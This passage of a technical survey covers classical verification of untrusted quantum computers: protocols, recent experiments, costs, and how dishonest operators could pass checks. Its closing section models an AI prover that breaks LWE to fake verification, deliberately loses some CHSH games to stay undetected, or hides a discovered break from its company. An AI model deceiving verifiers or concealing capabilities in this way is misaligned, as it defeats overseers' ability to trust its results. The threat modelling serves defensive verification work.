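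Natarajan and Zhang closed this gap in 2023 for a game that verifies all of BQP. According to *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games* (2025), later work proved that the compiler is sound for every two-player game, but only in the limit of ever stronger encryption. A verifier can't use such a proof to work out how long its keys need to be.

In September 2026, Holler and Natarajan used the compiler to run Broadbent's protocol without sending any qubits. The verifier encrypts a list of measurements, and the prover performs them under the encryption on one half of each of its entangled pairs. This leaves the other halves in states that the verifier can work out from the encrypted results but the prover can't. In most runs the verifier continues with a self-test, and in the rest it uses the states for Broadbent's protocol. The encrypted part is the same in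 both cases, so a prover that passes the self-tests must also have prepared the right states for the computation.

Earlier methods could certify the same ten states, but their errors accumulated across the qubits, so keeping the total error fixed for a circuit with g gates would have taken work proportional to about g⁴. Holler and Natarajan's self-test covers all the qubits together, and its error doesn't depend on the number of qubits. The work for the whole protocol grows only slightly faster than g, compared with g³ for Mahadev's. But the number of rounds grows with the number of layers of T gates, and the protocol doesn't hide the circuit from the prover.

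Researchers can also replace the hardness assumption with a physical one, a limit on the prover's memory. *How to Verify that a Small Device is Quantum, Unconditionally* (2025) outlines a way to combine claws with a compiled game so that the check is sound against any prover within that limit, however fast it computes.

### Checking samples

The protocols above check yes-or-no answers. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Constant-round Blind Classical Verification of Quantum Sampling*, gave the first classical check for samples, such as the outputs of a quantum generative model. They had to solve two problems. A test round in Mahadev's protocol checks the commitment but doesn't give the verifier a sample, and repeating the protocol doesn't help because samples have no general equivalent of a majority vote.

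Chung and colleagues solve this by having the prover commit to N history states. The verifier picks one at random to produce the sample, tests all the others, and accepts only if every test passes. A prover that corrupts a single state escapes detection if the verifier picks that state for the sample, which has probability 1/N. Reducing this probability below one in a million takes more than a million states, whereas a yes-or-no answer needs only 20 runs. The bound they could prove is even weaker. It is proportional to 1/√N, which would require about a trillion states, ignoring constant factors.

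They also found a way to make any classical verification protocol blind without adding messages. The verifier encrypts its input, and the prover runs its side of the protocol under quantum homomorphic encryption.

A similar limit affected protocols that prepare quantum states remotely. *Quantum cryptography with classical communication* (Gheorghiu, Metger and Poremba, 2022) showed how a classical client can make a server prepare qubits in the states 0, 1, plus or minus without the server knowing which. The error shrinks only polynomially as the protocol gets longer, so it can be too large for cryptography, where an attacker's chance of success often has to be negligible.

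### Testing a state without destroying it

To get past the 1/N limit, the verifier has to test the same state that it will use for the output. This is difficult because measurements usually destroy the state. For example, measuring a plus state directly destroys it, but measuring only whether it is plus or minus gives plus with certainty and leaves it unchanged. In general, a measurement barely disturbs a state if the result was almost certain beforehand.

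An honest prover is almost certain to pass a well-designed test, so learning only whether it passed would do little damage to its quantum state. Mahadev's verifier instead collects a separate, mostly random result for every qubit, and the prover has to destroy the state to produce these results.

Kalai, Khurana and Raizes (2026), in *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing it*, found a way for the verifier to learn only whether the state passes. Their February paper changes the protocol in three ways:

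1. The prover works out its answers to the verifier's questions but keeps them in superposition. It commits to them using a function in which every possible answer can lead to the same output, so measuring the output doesn't reveal the answer.
2. The verifier reveals the secret key it would have used to check the answers. The prover then proves that it holds answers that the verifier would accept. This proof looks the same whichever acceptable answers the prover uses, so it doesn't collapse the superposition.
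3. The verifier reveals the trapdoor for the commitment. The prover uses it to undo the commitment, then runs its own computation backwards to recover the original state.

The test also had to change, because even a correct history state gives varying results in the version Mahadev used. The February paper uses a newer version by Ma and Natarajan that a correct state passes almost every time. A false claim can pass a single test with probability close to 1, so the verifier has to test many times. It can now do this with one copy of the state, whereas earlier protocols needed a new copy for each repetition. This is essential when the prover can't copy the state, for example when it is a quantum banknote or an access credential.

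The security proof has to show that one could extract a valid state from any successful prover, yet an honest prover gets its state back. If both happened in the same run, there would be two copies of the state, which would violate the no-cloning theorem. To prevent any single run from allowing both, the protocol uses two kinds of function keys that the prover can't tell apart. One kind allows the prover to recover its state. The other allows someone with the trapdoor to extract the prover's answers but collapses the superposition.

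The prover also depends on the verifier's cooperation. If the verifier withholds the trapdoor at the end, the prover may not recover its state. The paper suggests ways to prevent this but doesn't prove they work.

### An untrusted server as a private quantum computer

The February method doesn't solve the sampling problem, because the commitment no longer binds the prover once the verifier reveals its checking key. A dishonest prover could pass the test and then replace the state before producing the sample. In October 2026, Kalai and colleagues found a way to keep the key secret. With their method, the verifier can measure a property of the prover's state without the prover learning which property.

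The toy claw shows how this is possible. The server holds a superposition of qubit 0 with input 01 and qubit 1 with input 10. The client tells it to report the first bit of the input, either unchanged or with the qubit's value added modulo 2. The first bit is 0 when the qubit is 0 and 1 when the qubit is 1, so reporting it unchanged measures the qubit. With the qubit's value added, the result is 0 in both cases, so reporting it leaves the qubit unmeasured. If the two inputs had started with the same bit, the instructions would have had the opposite effects. The server knows at most one of the inputs, so it can't tell whether it has measured the qubit.

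The real protocol uses random combinations of bits. It also needs extra randomness, because an attack breaks the simple version when the client's question involves several bits. The paper credits ChatGPT 6 with finding the attack and suggesting the fix.

Kalai and colleagues combine this method with a new kind of commitment that stays binding after repeated measurements. To get a verified sample:

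1. The server commits to a history state.
2. The client tests the state repeatedly, learning only whether it passes each time.
3. The client asks for the clock reading. If it shows the final step, the server measures the output and the client decodes the sample.
4. If the clock shows an earlier step, the client helps the server recover its state. The server runs the circuit backwards, and they start again.

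The client tests the same state that it then uses, so the error no longer depends on the server's chance of hiding one bad state among N. The error is negligible, assuming only that the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard for quantum computers.

The client can also keep the computation secret by encrypting the description of the circuit and having the server run it under homomorphic encryption. This lets the client keep a private quantum state on the server between computations. The hidden circuit ends by encoding the remaining quantum state with a secret key, and the next hidden circuit starts by checking the encoding and removing it. In between, the server stores the state but can't read it, or alter it without being detected. A client with no quantum hardware can therefore use the server almost like its own quantum computer. It can also prepare any state it can describe and give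 it to the server without revealing the description.

The server can stop cooperating at any time, and the client then loses the stored state. The guarantee for samples applies to runs that the server completes. The protocol handles only circuits whose amplitudes are real numbers, but any quantum circuit can be rewritten that way. For the full two-party protocol, the security proof is slightly weaker than cryptographers would like. It shows that the real protocol and an ideal one differ by less than any chosen inverse power of the key length, but the proof's simulated attacker takes longer to run as that difference shrinks. This result is enough for negligible error in any security test that a referee can run efficiently. ChatGPT 6 has proposed a construction that would remove the limitation, and the researchers are evaluating it.

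Persistent memory could help with the tripwires that Sevilla and Moreno discussed. A client could divide a long quantum computation into stages and run a hidden check on the stored state between stages. The check would have to leave a correct state almost undisturbed, and the client would need to know in advance what a correct state looks like.

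## What the full protocols cost, and what can be checked on the machines of 2026

A protocol with an efficient honest prover can still be impossible to run, because the work may grow as a very large power of the circuit's size. Holler and Natarajan compare seven protocols that let a classical verifier check any computation in BQP. Their resource measure combines the prover's gates and running time, the entangled pairs and the messages, counted over enough repetitions to leave a fixed gap between the acceptance rates for true and false claims.

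Five of the seven protocols appear in earlier sections. The other two are Gheorghiu, Kashefi and Wallden's two-machine protocol from 2015 and Zhang's single-machine protocol from 2022, which checks measurement-based computations. In the table, g is the number of gates and n is the number of qubits. The security factor s depends on the length of the cryptographic keys and differs between protocols. The fourth column gives each formula's value for a million gates on 100 qubits.

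| Protocol | Machines | Growth in total work | One million gates | Soundness depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani | 2 | At least g^8192 | 10^49,152 | No communication |
| Gheorghiu, Kashefi and Wallden | 2 | At least g^2048 | 10^12,288 | No communication |
| Grilo | 2 | At least n × g² | 10^14 | No communication |
| Coladangelo and colleagues | 2 | g × log g | 2 × 10^7 | No communication |
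| Mahadev | 1 | g³ × s | 10^18 × s | LWE |
| Zhang | 1 | g × s | 10^6 × s | LWE and an idealised hash |
| Holler and Natarajan | 1 | g × s, with s including powers of log g | 10^6 × s | LWE |

These growth rates omit constant multipliers, so they are not exact gate counts, but they still show which protocols are too slow to be practical. A quantum computer that performs a million gates a second would run the circuit itself in one second. At the same speed, 2 × 10^7 steps would take 20 seconds, 10^14 about three years and 10^18 about 32,000 years, not counting any security factor.

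### What the security factors do to the ranking

The comparison gives s only as an unspecified power of the key length. For a key length of 128, the second power is about 16,000, the third about 2 million and the fourth about 270 million. Two-machine protocols don't have this factor, so Coladangelo and colleagues' protocol probably needs the fewest resources of the seven for this circuit, provided that the verifier can keep the machines apart.

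Leaving out the factor s, Grilo's protocol needs 10^8 times the resources of Holler and Natarajan's. But s multiplies the resources Holler and Natarajan's protocol needs, and it could be large enough to cancel that difference. If s is 128^3 × 20, where 20 is the base-2 logarithm of a million, it is about 42 million, and Holler and Natarajan's protocol still needs slightly fewer resources. If s uses the fourth power of 128 instead, Grilo's needs fewer.

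The new protocol's advantage over Mahadev's is more certain. For a million gates, the new protocol does less work unless its security factor is 10^12 times larger than Mahadev's. For a thousand gates, that threshold falls to a million times, and the new protocol uses quantum homomorphic encryption, which is much more demanding than claw-free functions. Mahadev's protocol might therefore require less work for small circuits.

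Zhang's protocol has the best formula of the single-machine protocols, but it applies to measurement-based computations. An ordinary circuit first has to be converted to a fixed grid in which only neighbouring qubits interact, and bringing distant qubits together takes extra steps. With 100 qubits in a line, a single gate could need up to about 100 extra steps.

The new protocol's nearly linear growth also requires a stronger version of the LWE assumption, under which keys can stay very short as circuits grow. Under the usual version, the work grows slightly faster, as g^(1+ε) for any ε above zero. The number of rounds increases with the number of successive layers of T gates. A circuit with 10,000 such layers would need on the order of 10,000 rounds. If each took 10 milliseconds, the prover would have to preserve its quantum state for about 100 seconds.

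The number of qubits may be a bigger obstacle than the number of gates. In Mahadev's protocol, the prover has to store a function input for every qubit of the history state. If each input consists of 500 10-bit numbers, which is small for secure LWE, that adds 5,000 qubits for each qubit of the history state, or half a million for the 100 data qubits, plus more for the clock.

These would have to be logical qubits, each encoded in several physical ones so the machine can handle errors. For comparison, Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, expects breaking current encryption with Shor's algorithm to take low thousands of logical qubits and billions of gates.

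### What current machines can run

One of the IBM experiments described below ran 2,644 two-qubit gates on 76 physical qubits of a superconducting processor. About 0.18 per cent of these gates failed, or one in 550. Quantinuum's H2 trapped-ion machine has a lower error rate, about 0.08 per cent in recent runs, but only 56 qubits. A newer Quantinuum machine has 98. A million-gate circuit needs an error rate of around one in a million, which requires error correction.

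Companies are now building machines with about 100 logical qubits that may be able to perform up to a million operations, according to Hangleiter. Such a machine could barely run the example circuit and would have no capacity left for Mahadev's protocol or its successors. Broadbent's protocol is more realistic, because each round takes work roughly proportional to the circuit's size and about 1,120 rounds are enough. But the verifier would need a trusted device and a good connection for sending single qubits.

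### Noise and cheating

The checks that laboratories use today mostly test whether ordinary hardware errors have spoiled the result, which is a narrower problem than catching a dishonest prover. Noise affects a test run much as it affects a real run with similar gates, so researchers can learn about the real run from the test. But a dishonest prover can run the tests properly and make up the results of the real runs. Broadbent's protocol prevents this by hiding which runs are tests.

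Hangleiter describes the difference as one between physicists, who assume that nature isn't trying to fool them, and cryptographers, who worry that a seller might pass off a broken machine as a working quantum computer. Hangleiter compares today's experiments to the Bell-inequality tests of the 1980s, which gave good evidence about nature but left loopholes that a cheater could have used.

### Random circuit sampling

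Google ran the first of a series of experiments in 2019, using 53 qubits. A team at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) used 56 qubits in 2021. Google later used 70, and USTC used 83. Quantinuum used 56 trapped ions and then 98.

The usual measure of quality is *fidelity*, the overlap between the state the machine prepared and the ideal one, where 1 is perfect. The superconducting machines reached about 0.001 and the trapped-ion machines about 0.1. Both are low, but a random 53-qubit state would have a fidelity of about one in 10^16.

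Experimenters can't directly check that the output strings follow the right distribution, because that would take exponentially many samples. The cross-entropy score needs far fewer, but nobody could calculate it for the hardest circuits when the experiments took place. (Hangleiter subtracts 1 from the version of the score described earlier, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect machine scores 1.)

The teams therefore ran smaller circuits, or circuits of the same size with a simplifying structure, and extrapolated. Quantinuum also ran circuits forwards and then backwards and measured how often the machine returned to its starting state. Hangleiter calls the resulting estimate a "proxy of a proxy" for the fidelity.

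The cross-entropy score tracks the fidelity only if the error per qubit in each layer of gates is below a limit, which is inversely proportional to the number of qubits. Above the limit, the fidelity falls faster than the score as the circuit gets deeper. For example, if each layer multiplies the fidelity by 0.4 and the score by 0.6, the score is more than 3,000 times the fidelity after 20 layers. The classical programs that score well without doing the sampling exploit this gap. The error rate in Google's first experiment was right at the limit, and the rate in its later one was well below it.

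Fidelity also has a weakness, since a state can have high fidelity even when its direct measurement results are easy to imitate. If all the output probabilities of the ideal state are made equal but the phases of its amplitudes are kept, the fidelity is still about 0.79, yet measuring the new state directly gives random strings that anyone could produce with coin flips. A fidelity claim therefore means that the machine prepared a state that would also give good results under other measurements. In one recent experiment, the researchers chose the measurement only after the machine had prepared the state.

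The evidence that the scores are not just noise is fairly strong. Different extrapolations gave consistent scores, and when researchers later calculated the true score of the 2019 experiment, it agreed with Google's estimate within the error bars. The 2019 experiment is the only one in the series that a classical computer has reproduced. Hangleiter concludes that quantum computers have outperformed classical ones, although fewer than half of the researchers in his informal poll thought so.

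### Sampling with built-in error detection

In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago reported a way to get a lower limit on the fidelity without simulating the hard circuit or extrapolating from smaller ones. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, start from an easy circuit and turn it into a hard one:

1. They run a random circuit made only of Clifford gates. A classical computer can work out what this circuit should do, so they can measure the fidelity.
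2. They use 12 extra qubits to detect errors and discard every run in which one of them signals an error.
3. They insert T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, only in places where the gates don't affect the error signals.
4. They run the hard circuit and again keep only the runs without error signals.

Martiel and colleagues estimate the fidelity in the first step with measurements whose results are certain if the state is correct. In the entangled pair from the CHSH game, for example, the two qubits must give matching results when measured directly, and also when measured after a Hadamard gate on each. If each right result counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, the average over all such measurements equals the fidelity, and a random selection of them is enough for an estimate. They used 80 measurements and ran each 250,000 times. About 96 runs per measurement passed the error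 checks. The fidelity was 0.38, and would have been about 0.003 without the error checks.

The T gates leave the error signals unchanged, so the checks catch the same faults in both circuits. The hard circuit's fidelity can be lower than the Clifford circuit's only because of faults that affect the hard circuit's output but not the Clifford circuit's. Martiel and colleagues simulated many patterns of faults on a classical computer and estimated that such faults could lower the fidelity by at most about 0.01. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the hard circuit's fidelity was at least 0.349.

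The circuit had 64 data qubits, 73 layers of two-qubit gates and 314 T gates. The machine produced 1,389 usable samples in 14.5 minutes.

The guarantee assumes that the noise consists of random X, Y and Z errors, and the team randomised the gates to bring the noise closer to this form. It also assumes that the noise is the same in both circuits and that T gates add none. The last assumption is plausible because a T gate on this hardware only changes how the control system tracks a qubit. Unlike the cross-entropy score, this method does not need the noise to be weak, even or independent from one moment to the next.

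Martiel and colleagues tested their assumptions on circuits with 5 and 75 T gates, whose fidelity they could estimate in other ways, and the results agreed with the limit. They also identify noise that would defeat the method, such as pure Z errors at the T gates, which the error checks can't detect, but they consider such noise physically unrealistic.

IBM (2026) describes the qubits in the original version of the experiment as logical, but the machine detected errors without correcting them. It discarded all but about one run in 2,600. At the same discard rate per gate, it would keep about one run in 7 million for a circuit with twice as many gates, or roughly one sample every 27 minutes. Error detection alone therefore can't make circuits of a million gates practical.

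### A classical computer checks the first version

The original July experiment used 70 qubits in an open line, with 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates. In its announcement, IBM called the problem "classically intractable". In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan calculated the ideal probabilities of all 2,051 published output strings in 37 minutes on 256 GPUs (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026).

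A direct simulation goes through the circuit one layer at a time and stores 2^70 amplitudes. Manabe and colleagues instead started at one end of the line and worked along it one qubit at a time. Each pair of neighbours had a gate in every second layer, so 35 gates connected them over the 70 layers. Each gate adds one two-valued link, so the largest table had 2^35 entries and took up 256 GiB, which they spread over eight GPUs. The T gates did not make the simulation harder, because each acts on a single qubit.

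The calculated probabilities gave a fidelity estimate of 0.35, with a 95 per cent range of 0.30 to 0.40. This was consistent with the experiment's stated minimum of 0.284, so the simulation supported the fidelity claim but disproved the claim of intractability. Matching the quantum computer's output would have been even easier than checking it. A classical imitator could mix 583 correct samples with 1,468 random strings, which Manabe and colleagues estimate would take 10.6 minutes on the same GPUs, compared with the quantum computer's 16.1 minutes.

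Martiel and colleagues then joined the ends of the line to make the 64-qubit ring described above. A ring has no end from which to start the calculation, and the largest table would have about 2^64 entries, some 500 million times as many as for the line. Manabe and colleagues conclude that their exact method is impractical for the ring. Other methods may still appear. Menssen and colleagues describe an earlier IBM experiment on a magnetic model, with a qubit layout that nobody had studied before. Several groups simulated it classically soon afterwards.

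An auditor should therefore keep the full circuit and every output string, because a check that is impossible today may take half an hour next year. A later check is useful for investigating a machine's record, but not for deciding whether to act on its answer today.

### Changing the noise and repeating the measurement

IBM and the company Algorithmiq worked on a different output, an estimated average, in *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (Barron, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026). To produce an echo, their circuit runs a computation forward, slightly rotates some of the qubits, runs the computation backward, and measures how much of the original signal returns. The main version used 56 qubits and 1,488 two-qubit gates.

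Without the rotation, a perfect machine would return a signal of 1. If the real machine returns 0.4, noise has removed 60 per cent of the signal. If it then returns 0.2 with the rotation, the corrected estimate is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. This correction assumes that noise weakens both signals by the same factor.

Barron and colleagues tested the assumption by changing the noise. They slowed the gates, repeated the experiment on a second IBM processor, and added two kinds of artificial error. The uncorrected signals differed by up to a factor of two, but the five corrected ones agreed to within 0.03.

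Classical methods gave less consistent answers. The circuit's scattering setting controls how far the two halves of the echo fail to cancel. One classical method agreed with the quantum result when scattering was weak, and another when it was strong, but the two methods disagreed in between. IBM (2026) reported that no classical method had given reliable results over the whole range in the eight months since the problem's release.

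The agreement between the five settings is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular pattern of noise. It doesn't rule out an error common to all five. In shallow circuits that classical computers could check, the correction gave slightly high answers. Barron and colleagues tried a method that gives error bounds. They measured the noise in detail and cancelled its average effect. The true answers fell within the bounds, but the test used shallower circuits, with up to about 1,000 two-qubit gates, which classical computers could check. The bounds also depend on how accurate the noise model is.

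According to IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, a third team, from Qedma, RIKEN and BlueQubit, similarly validated its methods for reducing errors before applying them to a problem beyond leading classical simulations.

Google's Quantum Echoes experiment of 2025 also ran circuits forwards and backwards to measure an average. Two correct machines should get the same average, even though their random samples would differ, so Google presented the result as one that a second quantum computer could check. *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of classical simulation methods, reports that each of the largest circuits, with 65 qubits, took 2.1 hours on Google's Willow processor and would take an estimated 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer, about 13,000 times as long. For 40-qubit circuits, which were easier to compare, the quantum processor's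 signal-to-noise ratio was 5.4. Classical methods reached 5.3 for one part of the signal but only 1.1 for the other.

Barron and colleagues' two processors came from the same company and belonged to the same family, so they could share a systematic error. A second machine with a different design and owner would be a better check, and its operator should report its answer before learning the first machine's.

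### Testing whether a machine is quantum

Quantinuum demonstrated a test that doesn't assume that any computational problem is hard. The test is a game from *Unconditional and exponentially large violation of classicality* (Benedetti, Marin-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025). A referee uses a secret rule to divide all n-bit strings into two equal halves, then sends the player a superposition of every string in one half. The player must return a string from the other half.

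With two bits, one half might be 00 and 01. Each of these strings then has amplitude 0.707, while 10 and 11 have zero. The player applies a quantum operation that replaces every amplitude with twice the average minus its old value. The average is 0.354, so 00 and 01 drop to zero and 10 and 11 rise to 0.707. Measuring the state then gives a correct answer every time.

A player that can only measure the incoming state sees one string from the wrong half, and its best strategy is to return a different string. This works two-thirds of the time with two bits, but barely more than half the time with 37. Benedetti and colleagues prove that no classical strategy does better. The referee must use a new secret rule for every round, because a player with many copies of the same state could work out the rule.

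The game ran on H2 with strings of up to 37 bits, which took 55 qubits and an average of 228 two-qubit gates. At 37 bits, a player limited to classical strategies would score as high as H2 did by chance less than once in about 400 experiments. This shows that the game still works on noisy hardware.

The conclusion depends on trusting the referee's equipment, because an untrusted referee and player can collude to get a perfect score without a quantum computer. In the experiment, one Quantinuum machine served as both referee and player. A regulator would need its own device to prepare the states and a quantum connection to the operator's machine. The states are entangled, which makes them harder to prepare than the single qubits in Broadbent's protocol.

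Interactive tests of quantumness, which can use claw-free functions or the encrypted CHSH game, remove the need for the regulator's device. The difficulty is again key size, because with the 5,000-bit inputs in the earlier estimate, even one committed qubit would need a machine far larger than any described here. Physicists have run small versions on trapped ions, but a test that fits on about 100 noisy qubits has keys short enough for an ordinary computer to break.

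Martiel and colleagues point to another approach, in which the verifier hides a secret in the circuit. For example, a circuit can look random but produce one particular string unusually often. The verifier knows the string in advance and checks whether the machine finds it. This uses fewer qubits than protocols based on LWE, but its security depends on nobody finding a classical way to extract the string from the circuit.

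### How a dishonest operator could pass

Most of these checks would fail against an operator that wanted to deceive the verifier, even if they work well against noise.

| Check | What it assumes about the equipment | How a dishonest operator could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated cross-entropy score | Noise is weak and similar in easy and hard circuits | Run the easy circuits properly and return random strings for the hard one |
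| Sampling with error detection | Noise consists of random errors, is the same in both circuits, and doesn't come from T gates | Run the Clifford circuit properly, then invent strings and error signals for the hard one |
| Repeating an echo under different noise | Noise weakens the signal by the same factor with and without the rotation | Choose an answer and invent measurements that fit it |
| Repeating an average on a second quantum computer | The machines have independent errors | Arrange the answer with the second operator |
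| Complement game | The referee's state preparation is reliable | Tamper with the preparation device, or play honestly and lie about other jobs |
| Interactive test of quantumness | For full-length keys, only that the hard problem is hard | Break a short key, or pass the test and lie about other jobs |

The weakness in the first two checks is that the operator can see which circuit is the test. In the experiment with error detection, the easy and hard circuits are nearly identical, but anyone who receives the instructions can tell them apart by the T gates. Martiel and colleagues mixed the two kinds of run together over five hours, which averages out slow changes in the noise but doesn't stop the operator from telling them apart.

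The complement game and the interactive tests were designed for an untrusted player, but they show only that the machine can do something quantum. An operator with an excellent quantum computer could pass every round and still give a false answer about a molecule or a trained model. To prevent that, the verifier has to make the test indistinguishable from the real job or tie the answer to a commitment, as in Mahadev's protocol, and either method adds overhead.

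## Which assumptions hold when the machine is run by a capable AI

An unconditional guarantee already allows for a prover with unlimited computing power, so intelligence doesn't help the prover against it. A very capable AI can gain an advantage only by attacking a protocol's assumptions: that a mathematical problem is hard, that the verifier's choices are secret, that two machines can't communicate, or that a small device works as intended.

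### What an AI could do if it broke LWE

Suppose the AI can solve LWE at the key length that Mahadev's verifier uses. It can then recover the secret numbers from each function key, which tell it whether the key has claws and how to get from one half of a claw to the other. It cheats as follows:

1. It works out from the keys which measurement the verifier wants for each qubit, and invents results that would pass the history tests.
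2. For each direct measurement, it picks an input to f₀ if the invented result is 0, or to f₁ if it is 1, and sends the output as its commitment.
3. For each Hadamard measurement, it picks any input, sends the output and calculates the other half of the claw.
4. In a test round, it reports the inputs it picked. In a measurement round, it sends bits that decode to the invented results. With the toy claw of 01 and 10, it can send 000 for plus or 001 for minus.

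The false claim passes both kinds of round, so repeating the protocol 49 times doesn't catch it. An ordinary computer can carry out all four steps, so the AI doesn't need a quantum computer.

Other protocols based on LWE would fail too. In a compiled CHSH game, the AI could decrypt the first question and win every time, but a score above 85 per cent would expose it, so it would lose about 15 per cent of the games on purpose. In the protocol that lets a client keep a private quantum state on a server, an AI running the server could read and alter that state.

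### AI attacks on cryptography in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The model also found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

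On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI reported a more serious finding in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and did not name the affected algorithms. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards institute, because those rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

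This is reassuring for LWE because two of the NIST standards depend on a version of it. But the verification protocols use a different version, so whatever protects the standards may not protect the protocols.

### The version of LWE that the protocols need

NIST's standards for exchanging encryption keys (ML-KEM) and for signatures (ML-DSA) rely on Module-LWE. Every coefficient in the equations of plain LWE is a separate random number, but in Module-LWE the coefficients come in blocks, and the first row of each block determines the rest. If the first row of a four-by-four block is (2, 7, 1, 5), the next two are (−5, 2, 7, 1) and (−1, −5, 2, 7). This pattern makes keys much smaller, but it might also help an attacker.

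On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by one of its internal models, that exploits this pattern. The most practical earlier attacks had essentially ignored the pattern (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, gives the running time as roughly n^(p(k) × log n), where n is the block length, k is the number of blocks for each equation, and p(k) is a polynomial in k. The standards use blocks of length 256, so if p(k) were 1, the attack would take about 256^8, or 2^64, operations. With the actual p(k), CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2^1000 operations.

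Shortly before the paper's release, Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that structured problems of this kind could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Tsai quotes Aaronson's later update that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation needed for additional blocks. Adding blocks is how ML-KEM increases its security, and it is also where the attack performs worst.

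The protocols of Mahadev and of Kalai and colleagues assume only that plain LWE is hard. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on mainstream cryptosystems without the pattern, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that these systems are secure. A plain key with 500 unknowns and 5,000 equations, using 10-bit numbers, takes about 3 megabytes, and Mahadev's protocol needs one for every committed qubit, so an operator might suggest the structured version to save space. The overseer should refuse, because CIRG expects the new attack to improve soon. Classical attacks on structured lattices have also improved slightly, because OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an old conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

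In another respect, the protocols need a stronger assumption than the standards do, because their equations have to be more accurate relative to the size of the numbers. In Mahadev's protocol, the noise in the function outputs has to hide the small differences between the two halves of a claw. If an output contains 1,000 numbers that each differ by 1 before the noise is added, and the noise is spread evenly over W values, the chance that the output could have come from only one of the two functions is about 1,000/W. Such an output would accidentally measure the qubit. To keep the chance of this below one in a million, W must be at least a billion and the modulus must be larger still, whereas ML-KEM's modulus is only 3,329.

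The errors in the key itself stay small, so a larger modulus makes them smaller relative to the modulus and the secret easier to find. The usual remedy is to add unknowns, roughly in proportion to the number of digits in the ratio of modulus to error. In this example, the protocol would need almost three times as many unknowns as an encryption scheme of similar strength, so the prover would need more qubits.

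Anthropic's other lattice papers offer some support for these parameters. *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (每日天使, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the release, lists one that proves a quantum equivalence between LWE with small relative errors and a standard problem of finding short lattice vectors. A fast attack on one problem would therefore give a fast attack on the other. This is good evidence that small errors don't introduce a special weakness, but an overseer can't use it to decide how long a key should be.

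The fastest version of Holler and Natarajan's protocol requires LWE to be sub-exponentially hard, which means that the time for any attack must grow faster than every quasi-polynomial, such as n^(log n), where n is the number of unknowns. If someone found an attack on plain LWE that took n^(log n) steps, the security proof of the slightly slower version would still hold, because it only assumes that no polynomial-time attack exists. However, that version would need much longer keys. Making the attack take 2^128 steps would require about 2,500 unknowns, and making it take 2^256 steps would require 65,536. Against an attack that takes exponential time, doubling the number of unknowns would be enough to go from 2^128 steps to 2^256.

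AI has already helped find a fast algorithm for a related problem. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) describes an algorithm that extracts a secret from a collection of quantum states. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found it in a conversation with the author. The known way to convert LWE equations into similar states yields only polynomially many usable ones, but the algorithm needs quasi-polynomially many. For n = 500, the polynomial n² is 250,000, while the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) is about 10^24. A better conversion or a less demanding algorithm could turn this into an attack on plain LWE.

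As of December 2026, nobody has published an attack that breaks the protocols at suitable key lengths. But long-standing beliefs about lattice problems changed within a few months, so an overseer should choose keys with a large security margin and be ready to replace them.

### Breaks that come too late, and breaks that nobody reports

Soundness only has to hold until the prover has sent its final answer. If someone first breaks LWE in 2030, the AI can't change what it sent in 2026, so the verifier's decision remains as well supported as it was. Encryption, by contrast, often has to stay secure for decades, because someone can record a message now and decrypt it when an attack appears.

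Some uses of the protocols do need LWE to stay hard for longer. A later break would reveal the data in a blind computation. It would also let anyone forge an old transcript, so an auditor who wants to use a transcript as evidence should publish its hash when the protocol runs. A client's quantum state needs protection for as long as it is stored on a server, and an attacker can work on reusable keys for as long as they are in use.

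Fresh keys and a deadline help, but they don't make short keys safe. An attack requiring 2^60 operations would take 13 days on a computer that performs a trillion operations a second. If the AI could divide the work among 10,000 such computers, the attack would take about two minutes.

A secret break that comes before the run is much worse, because the AI can use it immediately. The timing argument protects an overseer only if no break exists yet, and the overseer may be unable to know this. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding both their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Anthropic's lattice results reached outside cryptographers two weeks before they became public, and the coset algorithm, which ChatGPT found in July, appeared in a paper in November. A company that runs advanced AI on its own quantum computer might also be the first to learn of a new attack, or the AI could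 find one without telling the company.

A verifier could not detect the break from the protocol's transcript, because the AI can make its answers look like an honest prover's. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. But this check requires the attacker to hand over the code.

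Green also sees a benefit in AI codebreaking. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green argues that people will have better reasons to trust any hard problems that survive it. This works only if laboratories report failed attacks as well as successful ones. CIRG asks them to disclose which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

An overseer can also avoid depending on LWE alone. Holler and Natarajan note that researchers can build compiled games from other cryptographic assumptions. If the overseer requires one check based on LWE and another based on a different problem, the AI must defeat both to get a false claim accepted. However, this requires running two protocols, and an AI that has broken one problem may be good at breaking others.

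### Keeping the verifier's choices secret

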